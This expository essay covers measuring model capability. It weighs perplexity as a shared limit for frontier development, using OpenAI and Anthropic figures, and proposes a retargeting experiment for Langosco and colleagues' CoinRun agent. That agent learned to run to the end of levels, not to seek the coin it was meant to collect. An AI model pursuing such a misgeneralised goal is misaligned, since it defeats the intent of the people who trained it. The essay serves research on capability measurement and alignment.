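An experimenter can measure how well a language model predicts text without naming any other task. One such measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that pretraining minimises.

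In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. On OpenAI's main test data, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. When OpenAI's models reached about 0.76, they began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

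Pachocki describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways of eliciting capabilities that pretraining has already created. If that is right, perplexity could measure a model's latent competence before anyone retargets it. A retargeting test would then show how much of that competence a given method can elicit.

Perplexity still weights tasks implicitly, through the choice of test text. OpenAI's published figures measure perplexity on its own internal code. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also vary with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With longer tokens, the model makes fewer but harder predictions for the same text.

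Nor does a pretraining score reflect what happens afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises this objection on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives his comparison of pretraining loss with a capability index that Anthropic uses:

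| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores 12 points below o3. A limit based only on loss would therefore restrict GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

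These figures show that loss is a poor measure of what a finished model can do, but they don't show whether it is a good measure of latent competence. Reinforcement learning may have taught o3 skills that its pretrained version lacked, or GPT-4.5 may have had more latent skill than o3 but received less training to bring it out. To find out, OpenAI could train both pretrained models with the same reinforcement learning method and compare how much training each needs to reach an index of 149. If the model with the lower loss needed much less training, that would support Pachocki's view.

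In Han and colleagues' experiment with weight decay, models with slightly worse loss did better after fine-tuning, which suggests that lower loss doesn't always mean a model is easier to adapt. Perplexity may still be useful for tracking large changes over several years, but it shouldn't replace a retargeting test when two models have similar losses.

### Testing the CoinRun agent

Langosco and colleagues tested their trained CoinRun agent in changed levels without retraining it, so their results do not show how readily it could learn to seek the coin.

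Langosco and colleagues' evidence of capability is also narrow. They counted deaths and failures to finish in the training levels, where the coin was usually at the far end. A low count shows that an agent can run to the end of such a level, but not that it can turn back for a coin it has passed or jump to a ledge on its left.

A retargeting experiment would continue training the finished agent with the same algorithm, but with the coin in a random place in every level. The experimenter would count the steps until the agent collected coins as often as agents trained on randomly placed coins from the start, then compare this with the number an untrained network needs. If the untrained network took 100 million steps and the finished agent took 1 million, the ratio would be 0.01, and the agent would count as capable of the intended task under Shah and colleagues' definition.

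The target needs to be well above the rate at which an agent collects coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated that rate by checking how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it. The original agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so it may have been weakly attracted to coins even before retraining.

The experimenter should run the test with both the agent's old critic and a new one. The old critic gave high values to the end of a level, and across 950 images a coin's presence did not significantly change its estimates. Correcting those estimates would take training even if the policy could already steer towards a coin. The experimenter should also report results separately for coins that require the agent to turn back, since it may never have practised the movements needed.

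Even a ratio of 0.01 could mean only that the agent runs and jumps well and quickly learns what to fetch. Retraining a third agent, which had trained for just as long to reach the end of levels without coins, would help show whether the original agent had learned anything about coins. If both agents needed about the same amount of retraining, the original agent's advantage over an untrained network would come from knowing how to get through levels. If the original agent needed much less, it had probably also learned something about coins that it wasn't using.
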